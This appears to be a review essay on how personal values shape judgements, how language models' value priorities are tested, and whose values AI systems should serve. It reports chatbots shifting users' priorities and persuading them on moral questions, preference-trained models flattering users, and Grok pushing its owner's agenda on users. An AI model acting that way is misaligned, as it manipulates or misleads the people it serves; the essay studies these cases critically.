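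*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change how important values were to people, including the first one from Cardiff. The experiments generally succeeded, with small to medium effects on average. In Israel, a half-hour exercise in which students read about the benefits of caring for others and wrote an essay in favour of it raised self-transcendence by about half a standard deviation. In another experiment with the same exercise, self-transcendence was still 0.43 standard deviations higher four weeks later. Hardly any of the other experiments followed people for long. One in Japan did so for three months, by which time only three of the values that had risen were still higher.

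Most participants were students, and Russo and colleagues warn that failed experiments may never have been published. A more basic problem for studying judgement is that nearly all the experiments measured whether people's ratings of values changed, not whether they then judged anything differently.

One experiment in the review suggests that the case people are judging can also change their value priorities. Participants read about a conflict between protecting the environment and making money, and the importance they gave each value changed with the details of the story, except among people who rated the two values as equally important. Some of the correlation between values and judgements may therefore arise because judging a case affects how people rate their values.

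Sverdlik and Rechter came closer to a direct test in their second study, with 251 women at Israeli colleges. Each woman read descriptions of six imaginary students who, depending on random assignment, all favoured conservation, all favoured openness or all favoured universalism. She paired up the students who seemed most alike, then said how far she agreed with three dehumanising statements, such as "Some people deserve to be treated like animals".

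The orthodox women agreed least after reading about conservation (an average of 2.31) and most after reading about openness (3.29). The secular women agreed most after reading about conservation (2.47) and least after reading about universalism (1.76). These differences are a little over half a standard deviation, and they fit the idea that bringing the same value to mind can shift judgements in opposite directions in different communities.

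The study had no neutral group, though, so it can't show whether conservation made the orthodox women less harsh or openness made them harsher. The researchers also didn't check that the task brought the intended values to mind, and they didn't register their predictions in advance. The result for secular women was barely statistically significant. Of these studies, this one gives the best evidence that values can change a moral attitude, but it needs repeating with men as well as women.

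### How much of a judgement priorities explain

Priorities predict judgements best in the eight-country study, where personal values explained an extra 9% and 15% of the variation in strictness. Effects of this size can still be useful for comparing people. If the scores follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.38 and 0.53 mean that the more conservation-leaning of two randomly chosen students would be the stricter judge 62% and 68% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% by guessing.

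Even with religion, politics and country included, the full analyses explained only 21% to 35% of the variation. In the Israeli study, gender, schooling and either conservation or openness together explained only about 10% of the variation in excuses. Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error. Vauclair and colleagues measured openness with only a few items, and answers to those items did not agree closely, so the true link with judgement is probably stronger than they found. But they also chose acts on which values were especially likely to matter, so their results may not carry over to other acts.

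Someone who knew only that the old man's daughter puts security first could therefore guess her opinion on the care home somewhat better than chance. To predict it confidently, they would also need to know how likely she thinks a fall is, what her community expects of a good daughter, and whether she sees the move as protecting her father or abandoning him.

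## Tests of the values language models express and their effect on users

The old man's daughter might ask a chatbot whether he should move. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. The reply could emphasize the steep stairs or her father's wish to stay at home, and either choice puts one value ahead of another even if the reply recommends nothing. Researchers have begun to test language models for value priorities, much as psychologists test people, and to check whether talking with a model changes which values its users put first.

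In this research, a model's values are simply tendencies in its answers. Nothing in the tests depends on whether the model cares about anything.

### Questionnaires, dilemmas and real conversations

Researchers can give a model a values questionnaire that thousands of people have answered, which makes it easy to compare models with people. But the questions are about a life that a model doesn't have (how important its friends are, for example), and a model's answers may not match the advice it gives. Psychologists have at least measured how closely people's ratings are linked to their conduct.

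Testing a model with dilemmas is closer to asking it for advice. A researcher could describe the father's situation and make the model choose between the care home and his own house. This shows which value the model puts first when two conflict. But someone has to decide which value each option serves, and a forced choice rules out answers such as trying a carer at home first.

Real conversations show what users actually receive. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study of such conversations in 2025, *Values in the Wild*. But users choose the topics and models adapt to them, so a count of the values expressed describes both the model and its users. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites research on everyday use which found that the values models express depend on the task and partly mirror the user's own. If the daughter writes that she is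 frightened of a fall, a reply full of concern for safety may reflect her priorities more than the model's.

### A survey of 106 models

The largest questionnaire study so far is *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Each question appeared in 625 imaginary settings, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. The researchers scored the models' answers on Schwartz's ten values, and did the same for the answers of about 95,000 people who had taken the survey between 2017 and 2022.

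They sorted the people into five types by their scores.

| Type | Share of people | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High self-direction and stimulation |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low scores on all ten values |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction |

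Zhang and colleagues compared models with people by measuring the distance between their sets of ten scores, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences. Two profiles that match on nine values and differ by 0.5 on the tenth are therefore 0.5 apart. As a benchmark, they used the average distance among people, 0.53. The 12 leading models that they class as closed-source, such as GPT-5, were on average 0.98 from the human average, and ten open-source models were 0.75 from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest away, at 1.51.

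The two most different countries were 0.48 apart on a related measure that also accounts for how spread out the answers are. Most models were more than 0.48 from even their nearest country. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of the people in any country. Nine of the 12 closed-source models came closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest human type. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have "crystallized" into a narrow, idealised set of values outside the range of human groups. They attribute this largely to training, which they think amplifies the values that people describe most favourably.

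A few models were exceptions. Doubao 1.5 and two small versions of Hunyuan, all Chinese models, were about as typical as an ordinary person, at 0.54, 0.51 and 0.41 from the human average. Two Claude models were only slightly further from it (0.61 and 0.64), and their answers varied about three times as much as the closed-source average.

The comparison with countries also exaggerates how unusual the models are. It sets the spread of one system's repeated answers against the spread among thousands of different people. One person who answered the survey in 625 imaginary settings would probably also vary less than a whole country. And a profile far from every country's average isn't necessarily inhuman, since the average distance between people is larger than the distance between the two most different countries.

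### How survey answers became values

The World Values Survey asks about religion, politics, economics and social life, so somebody had to decide which of Schwartz's values each answer expresses. Zhang and colleagues gave this job to five language models and settled the labels by majority vote. A person's score for a value is then:

**score = the average of the person's answers to all questions with that label, each on a scale from 0 to 1**

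One example from Zhang and colleagues is a question about how important friends are in a person's life. All five models labelled it as both stimulation and conformity, which the researchers present as a sign of high confidence. Someone who answers "very important" therefore gets 1.00 towards both values, and someone who answers "rather important" gets 0.66, so a model that gives the conventional answer about friends scores as both more adventurous and more obedient. This is odd because the question seems to be about benevolence, and stimulation and conformity belong to opposing groups.

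Agreement among the five models is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Four of the five were also among the models being tested. Zhang and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

Other evidence suggests that such labels are often wrong. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 1,000 short Russian texts to 21 models and asked which of Schwartz's values each text expressed. Among the 20 models with usable output, the first choice was right 68% of the time, and the top three included the right value 89% of the time. About half the errors went to a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle. The models labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%, so the errors don't cancel out.

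The best model in that test was right 86% of the time, and stronger labellers might do better. The task is also hard for people. Two human annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts.

A better check is to compare Zhang and colleagues' labels with what psychologists already know about people, and the two don't match. With these labels, the average person ranks universalism first, power second and conformity third, whereas power came last in Schwartz and Bardi's samples. Correcting for each person's average rating would not change this order. The most likely explanation is that most people answer many of the questions labelled "power" favourably for other reasons.

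The paper is also inconsistent in places. It describes the Curious Idealist as high in stimulation and self-direction, but its table of results lists power, universalism and conformity as that type's top three values. Its formula for people averages the answers, while its formula for models adds them up and counts some of them negatively. If the actual calculations differed in this way, part of the gap between models and people would come from the scoring method.

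Despite these problems, the study is reasonable evidence that many models answer alike. Models that give similar answers get similar scores whatever the labels are, so the clustering of models is probably real. But the values they appear to cluster around depend entirely on the labels, so the study is poor evidence that their answers favor stimulation.

### Growth over connection in Reddit dilemmas

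Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, used real dilemmas instead of survey questions. They took 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's questions. Each post described a choice between two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the main value behind each option. Two of the researchers checked 800 labels and both accepted 92% of them.

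Chen and colleagues grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four families that closely match Schwartz's larger groups (in parentheses): exploration and growth (openness to change), security and stability (conservation), achievement and impact (self-enhancement), and benevolence and connection (self-transcendence). They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick an option in every dilemma without explaining why.

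A family's winning rate is the average of its results against the other three families. If growth won 60% of its conflicts with connection, 55% of those with security and 50% of those with achievement (invented figures), its winning rate would be 55%. The three results count equally, however often each type of conflict occurs in the posts.

Benevolence and connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models. Growth beat both connection and security, but its lead over achievement was too small to distinguish from chance. The models also preferred growth to connection within each forum, although DeepSeek's preference was not statistically clear on the men's forum. All three models favoured security more often on the women's forum than on the careers forum.

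Chen and colleagues worry that advice of this kind could gradually weaken people's commitment to relationships. But they didn't compare the models' choices with people's, so their data can't show that the two differ. People often ask strangers about a friendship when it is going badly, and a sensible friend might also tell them to leave. Chen and colleagues also label each option as if only one value motivated it, but a daughter who moves her father into a care home may be acting on both security and benevolence.

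### The morals that models find in stories

Models can also reveal priorities without being asked to choose. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026), 588 people read a short summary of a novel and wrote down its moral. The study used 14 novels from 14 countries, with each summary available in 14 languages. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

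The two leading models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote story morals that were closer in meaning to a typical person's than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. Readers also preferred GPT-4o's morals to people's. But the leading models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

However, national culture explains little of the human variety. Morals written by people who read in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, where 1 means identical in meaning, and morals by people who read in the same language scored only about 0.01 higher. Most of the variety the models failed to reproduce was among individuals, as are most differences in value priorities.

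Wu and Piper then had GPT-4o and Gemini label the morals with Schwartz's ten values. With either labeller, the models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people's did, and power, achievement and hedonism less often. When GPT-4o did the labelling, 36% of the human morals and 3% of the models' expressed none of the ten values. With Gemini, the figures were 5% and 0.1%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the labeller.

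All three studies tested GPT-4o, and its values looked different in each. Its highest scores on the survey were for stimulation, universalism and achievement. In the Reddit dilemmas it chose connection least often, but its story morals stressed benevolence. These results can all be true, because a model can mention a value in a moral and still give it up in a dilemma. People, too, praise kindness more readily than they make sacrifices for it. A description of GPT-4o's values based on only one kind of test probably reflects the test as well as the model.

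### Are the answers too unstable to count as values?

Critics argue that if rewording a question changes a model's choice, the model has no values and only reacts to wording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection.

The researchers gave nine models three scenarios in which an AI system has to act or hold back. In the first, a chemical leak is developing, but the system's instructions tell it to wait for legal review. In the second, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer wants a direct answer about a bank's use of data, but the system is supposed to send a link instead. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

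Rewording a scenario without changing its stakes changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by as much as 99 percentage points, the largest gap among the nine models. Eight of the nine had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

Some models were also unpredictable when the wording stayed the same. Libert and colleagues measure decisiveness as:

**decisiveness = 1 − 4p(1 − p)**

Here p is the share of runs in which the model acts. The score is 1 if the model always or never acts and 0 if it acts half the time. In the bank scenario, six of the nine models averaged below 0.20 across the five levels of stakes. A model that acted at the same rate at every level would score below 0.20 if that rate were between about 28% and 72%. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act in line with chosen intentions or values, and Libert and colleagues conclude that systems like these are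 not yet the kind of thing it can apply to.

Other results from the same experiment suggest more order, as most models responded sensibly to rising stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when it cost slightly more and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. Choices clearly went back and forth as the stakes rose in only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Libert and colleagues accept that the models have recognisable preferences, but describe these preferences as a bias on top of a random process.

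Chen and colleagues found that about 92.5% of choices stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two options. This is a less demanding test than rewriting the whole scenario, and they ran it with the randomness of the model's output set to its minimum. In Zhang and colleagues' study, changing the imaginary setting shifted scores for power, stimulation and hedonism a good deal but barely affected universalism and benevolence. Direct instructions can also change scores. One prompt raised a small model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, though similar attempts to raise its score for tradition had little effect.

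Zhang and colleagues offer a further but weak argument for stable values. They asked two models which emoji fitted a message, putting each question to each model five times. The answers to more than half the questions were inconsistent, though the models repeated the same wrong answers more often than they gave right ones. The researchers take this as a sign that stable values underlie the variation, but repeatedly choosing the wrong emoji is little evidence that a model holds a value.

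Much of the disagreement comes from confusing averages with single answers. Suppose a model favours growth over connection in 60% of 10,000 dilemmas. Chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than one percentage point, so the preference is real, but it is a weak guide to the model's answer in any one dilemma. The daughter might get the opposite reply from her chatbot by rephrasing her question. Across millions of conversations, the same preference could still affect many people. Libert and colleagues didn't give their scenarios to people, so it is unknown how much human decisions would change with the wording.

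Values also change from one version of a model to the next, according to Zhang and colleagues. Findings about GPT-4o may therefore not apply to newer OpenAI models.

### What a ten-minute chat does to users

If models favour some values, users might pick them up. Rahman and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of 200 adults in the United States. Each participant read three dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time, and wrote at least 30 words of advice about each. Every dilemma involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to others. In one, a man could take a better-paid job in another city, but he would have to leave a place that he and his partner like. In another, an 18-year-old wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the last, a 23-year-old who cares for a disabled sibling and pays half the rent has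 signed a lease two hours away.

After each piece of advice, participants answered a different set of 19 items from the 57 in Schwartz's revised portrait questionnaire. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas and of the three sets so that neither order could explain a difference between groups.

Participants advised on the first and last dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the middle one, 150 participants discussed it with a chatbot, 50 each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for at least five messages or up to ten minutes. They didn't know which model they had. Each chatbot had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason and never recommends a decision. The instructions named no values. Every chat began with the same request for the main things to weigh. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, also labelled "thinking partner". Rahman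 and colleagues had compiled it from the three models' restatements of the considerations already in the dilemma.

They scored each participant's answers on a single scale:

**personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2**

The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, and the weights reflect how many items measure each group of values. A score of zero means personal and social values matter equally. All four groups of participants began slightly on the social side.

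| Chatbot | Extra rise in personal focus, compared with the fixed text | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the rise divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores (0.84). The effects are small to medium, similar to those in experiments where people argue for a named value, though nobody tried to promote one here. The differences between the chatbots were too small to distinguish from chance.

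Most of the change came from self-enhancement (caring about success and status), which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 more than in the control group. Participants' concern for others stayed about the same. Their corrected score for self-transcendence fell because their average rating of all the items went up, while their uncorrected ratings of self-transcendence hardly moved.

After the last dilemma, the chatbot groups no longer differed clearly from the control group, partly because the control group had changed. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27, only part of the way back to where they started. The score of the control group, who had never chatted, rose by a further 0.11, which accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing.

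### What could explain the shift

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots passed on a bias towards personal success and independence. This bias is typical of Western populations, and other researchers have found it in models' answers. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. But Rahman and colleagues did not measure which values the chatbots emphasised in these conversations, so the explanation remains a guess.

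Time spent on the dilemma is another possible explanation. The chat groups typically spent almost four minutes longer on the middle dilemma than the control group, and they had to write messages as well as read. Thinking harder about someone's career or lease might by itself bring personal goals to mind. A chatbot could also raise new considerations, which the control text did not. A group that spent the same time discussing the dilemma with another person, or making notes alone, would help separate these explanations.

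It is also unclear whether the shift affected anyone's advice. The researchers didn't record whether participants recommended the personal or the social option, so nobody knows whether more of them told the 23-year-old to leave. Participants clearly used their chats, since their advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation about the same dilemma with the same model. But their advice did not become more alike, and their value rankings moved in a similar direction from different starting points without converging.

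The participants were all American, and each advised strangers in a single session of about half an hour. The study doesn't show whether someone who discusses her own father with a chatbot every evening would be affected more or less. She might be affected more because she cares about the outcome and the shift could build up, or less because she already has firm views.

### Chatbots that set out to persuade

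Chatbots instructed to persuade can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. Their judgements shifted, and the shift lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

The two experiments measured different things, so they don't show that persuasion works better on the same outcome. Teng and colleagues measured moral judgements, which people may remember and repeat, while Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities just after a conversation that may have brought some of them to mind. The neutral chats in Teng and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with the moral question, whereas Rahman and colleagues' neutral chatbots discussed the dilemma itself. A chatbot that recommends nothing can therefore still affect what people prioritize,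 at least for a few minutes.

People's opinions of the chatbot didn't reveal its influence in either experiment. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. In Rahman and colleagues' study, ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities didn't reliably predict whose priorities had shifted.

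## Arguments over whose values a system should serve

Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to make recommendations, but a short conversation still shifted people's priorities towards success and status. Anyone who builds such a system therefore has reason to ask whose priorities it should follow. Alignment research often skips this question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers and found that most never define values and rely on "preferences" instead.

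Suppose the old man's daughter asks a chatbot to help her arrange his move into residential care. She is the user, and a company built the chatbot. Her father has the most at stake but isn't part of the conversation. The table shows five views on whose values should guide the chatbot, and roughly what each would mean for her request.

| Whose values | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| The user's | Helps the daughter arrange the move |
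| The developer's | Follows the company's policy on advice about care |
| Those of everyone affected | Considers the father's wish to stay as well as the daughter's fears |
| The majority's | Favours what most people would do in her place |
| Principles that people with different values could accept | Follows a rule that both children could defend, such as asking the father first |

### The user

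A chatbot has a good reason to follow the daughter's priorities rather than the company's, because she knows her family and the company has never met them. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this view in *Positive Alignment*. The group, which includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI to help people flourish, but thinks that users and communities should choose the goals. Otherwise, a system could push people towards hidden assumptions about the good life and present this as kindness. A user could still choose a system that holds her to her long-term goals, much as people hire a strict trainer.

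It is less clear what serving the user means. Gabriel (2020) considers several possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the starting point for much of the later debate. A system could follow the user's intentions rather than her literal words. If the daughter asks for the safest possible home, she doesn't mean a locked ward. But people sometimes intend harmful things, or intend something only because they have the facts wrong.

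A system could instead infer people's preferences from their behaviour, which would help when it has no instructions. But many preferences can explain the same behaviour. If the father never presses his emergency alarm, he may prefer to manage alone, or he may have forgotten he has one. People also want things that harm them, and those who have had little may stop wanting more. For example, a man who has had no visitors for years may say he doesn't miss company.

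A system that followed what the user would want if she were rational and well informed would avoid some of these mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Gabriel then considers people's interests, such as health, security, autonomy and relationships. People disagree less about these than about what it is rational to want. But people aren't always entitled to what is in their interest, as when a thief gains from stealing. Even if the daughter is exhausted and the move would be good for her, that doesn't settle whether her father should go.

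Gabriel concludes that AI should follow moral principles, because these can combine the other aims and set limits on them. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, a system would do what the user asks unless doing so would harm someone else. Any such limit has to come from outside the user's wishes. However carefully a chatbot interprets the daughter's wishes, it won't find her father's claim to a say in where he lives unless she cares about it.

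### The developer

Developers know most about their systems and can change them, and a court can hold one company to account more easily than millions of users. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, similarly argued in September 2026 that safety was the developers' responsibility, and said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted the companies disciplined through product liability rather than government approval. Strict European rules on liability are due to start on 9 December 2026.

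Liability gives companies a reason to prevent injuries that a court would recognise, but much less reason to consider how their products rank values. Suppose a chatbot regularly puts safety ahead of independence, and thousands of old people move into care a year earlier as a result. None of them could easily point to a defect in the product, although the company's ranking of the two values would have influenced each decision.

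A developer's priorities can also conflict with those of its users. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" when people had asked it about other things. The newsletter jasmi.news gives this as an example of a chatbot aligned with its owner but not with its users. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, but under either explanation users had no say in how Grok behaved.

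Some developers write their principles down, which at least lets outsiders dispute them. Laukkonen and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a model criticises its own answers using written principles, and the company trains it on the results. OpenAI sets out guidelines for its models' behaviour in a document called a model specification. Laukkonen and colleagues think current methods of this kind lean towards preventing harm, although developers could also use them to encourage virtues.

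Written principles still leave open what to do when two of them conflict. Suppose the chatbot's principles are to respect autonomy and to protect people from harm, and the father's options have the following invented scores out of 10.

| Option | Safety | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Care home | 9 | 2 |
| Own home with a visiting carer | 6 | 7 |
| Own home without help | 3 | 9 |
| Daughter's spare room | 5 | 5 |

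The spare room drops out because a visiting carer is better on both counts. Engineers call the remaining options the Pareto frontier, because none of them is beaten on both values by another. To pick one, the chatbot could give safety a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and independence the rest:

**total = *w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × independence**

Staying at home without help has the highest total if *w* is below 0.4, the visiting carer if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.625, and the care home if *w* is above 0.625. A chatbot that recommends the visiting carer is therefore acting as if *w* were in the middle range, even if nobody chose a value for it.

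*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system can avoid a hidden weighting of values only by choosing arbitrarily or by asking a person every time, which would be impractical on a large scale. It concludes that applying written principles requires the common measure that pluralists say doesn't exist. This goes too far, since Ross and Williams thought people could judge which consideration matters more in a particular case without a common scale. But even if they are right, somebody has to make that judgement, and nobody can predict it from the written principles.

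### Everyone affected

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses "shareholders" for the people who build, sell or use a system and "stakeholders" for those it affects. The daughter is a shareholder, while her father, who never uses the chatbot, is only a stakeholder. LaCroix expects the most serious failures when the shareholders and stakeholders are different people. A natural remedy is for a system to serve everyone it affects, and people often describe the aim of alignment this way, as serving "the values of humanity".

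LaCroix argues that this phrase is either empty or too abstract to guide a system. If it means the preferences that all people share, the set shrinks with each person added, because people want conflicting things. The father and his children may agree that he should have hot meals, but they disagree about where he should live, and there are billions of other people to include. If the phrase means ideals that everyone accepts, such as justice or welfare, these are too vague to act on. For example, "promote the father's welfare" could support moving him or leaving him where he is.

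Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that supports the charge of vagueness. The review found that the documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially over what these principles meant and to whom they applied. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

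LaCroix's argument is less convincing about prohibitions. A rule against helping someone plan an assault is specific, and people who disagree about nearly everything else can accept it. Such rules limit what a system may do, but they don't settle which of two good things should come first, so the argument still holds for cases like the father's.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance. The argument draws on economics, where a principal (such as an employer) relies on an agent (such as an employee) to act on the principal's behalf. With AI, this can go wrong because the system has a poor objective, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some people at others' expense. Predictive policing involves all three problems. Police want to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrests, which partly reflect where officers already patrol. It sends more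 officers to the same streets, where they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. Residents can't inspect or correct the software.

LaCroix therefore recommends asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. Regulators could control objectives, auditors could uncover hidden information, and public consultation could give affected people a say. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems take on more kinds of task and serve more varied people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a comparatively easy case because its goal was precise and few people had conflicting interests in it.

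Governance doesn't settle whose values a system should serve, because somebody still has to decide who sits on the committee and whose vote counts. LaCroix accepts this and expects the negotiation never to end. The further claim that nobody can measure misalignment when goals are complex seems too strong. A company could ask old people whose families had used its chatbot whether the advice took account of the old people's wishes. This crude measure could reveal a serious failure.

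### The majority

Following the majority gives everyone an equal say and prevents a company from imposing its own ranking. Preference training, the usual way of training chatbots, doesn't give everyone a say, though it may look like a vote. People judge which of two answers is better, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred answers. LaCroix says that this is mainly designed to match average preferences, which obscures real differences between groups. Kazeev and Phan (2026) say in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that the model ends up following whichever preferences the company happened to sample within its budget.

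A proper vote would not solve the problem of unjust majorities. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. A chatbot that followed local opinion there might tell a gay user he was ill. About 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment, and in some countries most adults believe this.

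Some of their other evidence is weaker. About nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting jobs through personal connections is common, but they are describing what happens and may hate the practice.

Gabriel adds that individuals' preferences are often inconsistent, and that every rule for combining rankings violates some condition that seems reasonable. People could discuss and then vote on a system's general principles instead of voting on each decision, but a majority could still adopt principles that mistreat a minority.

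### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way to choose principles rather than to identify the true moral theory, because even someone who had discovered that theory could not expect to convince everyone else. The political philosopher John Rawls thought reasonable people would always disagree about how to live. If so, a powerful technology built on one moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it. Berlin and other liberals had raised the same worry about governments.

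One way to choose principles is to look for those that people already accept for different reasons, and human rights are the best candidate. A religious person may support them because life is sacred, and a non-believer because they prevent suffering. Rights against violence are widely supported but cover few situations. Rights to food, health care and the like offer more guidance, but fewer people accept them. For example, a right against forcible confinement would prohibit a daughter from having her father carried out of his house, but it wouldn't determine how much a chatbot should help her argue with him.

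Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. He suggests they would want AI to be safe and probably to remain under some human control, and might give priority to the worst-off. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the daughter or the father would probably want the chatbot to ask what he wants. Her choice is harder to predict if he then insists on staying despite a serious risk of a fall.

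Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop the idea into an account of what alignment is. They reject two common targets as incomplete: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". An instruction to be helpful leaves open whom to help when a father and daughter want different things. They also think supporters of these targets justify them in the wrong way, neglecting the need to justify a system to the people it affects. In 2020 Gabriel compared procedures that might be fair. Gabriel and Keeling now hold that a system should be aligned with the principles a fair process produces, and that these can vary with the context. On this view, a care chatbot could satisfy every user and still be misaligned if nobody could justify its rules to the old people whose lives it affects.

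Critics doubt that a fair process is enough. LaCroix points out that people can agree on a procedure and still end up with a badly specified system that nobody can inspect, and that people with more power and expertise tend to dominate such procedures in practice. Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating hold bad values, the process may endorse those values.

Another difficulty is whether the people affected have to take part. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted actual discussion with them, and Levine and colleagues, who propose that a system should anticipate their objections. Anticipating objections is more practical, because a chatbot can't consult the whole family before every reply. But the paper also cites evidence that language models' simulations still fall short of the standards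 for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. A chatbot might attribute a typical old man's objections to the father and miss that he wants to stay because his wife is buried nearby.

Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that impartial deliberation could identify suitable principles. That is plausible for general rules, which people can examine at length before a system uses them, but less plausible for details that only the father could supply.

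### Five choices behind any pluralistic system

People who agree that a process should be fair still have to decide how to run it. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* lists five choices: criteria (what counts as a value), origin (whose values count), measurement, aggregation (how to combine the results) and legitimacy (what gives someone the right to make the other choices).

Suppose a company is training a chatbot to advise families. Reply A stresses the danger of falls, and reply B suggests ways for the father to stay at home. The company asks 100 people to rate each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 7. Sixty of them, all with ageing parents, give A a 6 and B a 5. The other 40, all over 75, give A a 2 and B a 6. The table shows how the company's choices could change which reply it trains the chatbot to give.

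| Choice | Leads to reply A | Leads to reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Ask which reply helps the daughter more | Ask which reply better respects the father's independence |
| Origin | Ask only people with ageing parents | Ask only people over 75 |
| Measurement | Record only which reply each person prefers (60 to 40 for A) | Record the ratings, which show that A's supporters barely mind and its opponents strongly object |
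| Aggregation | Count how many people rated each reply higher | Average the ratings (4.4 for A, 5.4 for B) |

Legitimacy concerns who has the right to make these choices. If the company makes them alone, it might consult only its customers, who are mostly old people's adult children. A panel that included old people might insist on consulting old people too.

In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes choices about values from choices about who has the authority to make them. She warns that companies could use superficial pluralism to disguise a single ranking. For example, a company could consult thousands of people about its chatbot's tone after deciding privately that safety always comes first. In a talk, Kasirzadeh (2024) said that developers' choices often seemed somewhat random and rested on unstated assumptions. She suggested borrowing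 criteria from psychology, such as Schwartz's values, instead of only asking people what they prefer. This would make the criteria clearer, but models' errors in labelling Schwartz's values show that measuring them is difficult too.

Kasirzadeh also argues that no single way to build a pluralistic system is correct, and that trying to agree on one contradicts pluralism. This doesn't quite follow, because pluralists can believe that some rankings of values are mistaken, and so can also believe that some procedures are worse than others. The framework is more useful for identifying hidden choices than for deciding how to make them.

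### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan think it is a mistake to start from what people prefer. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they tend to reward agreement when they judge a chatbot's replies, so preference training produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards that no user, community or majority could lower. The system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

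They allow pluralism above this floor. A system should adapt its language and manners to its users and respect differences over questions such as individualism and collectivism. They say that advice is incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age. The chatbot could therefore help the daughter plan a move or help the son keep his father at home.

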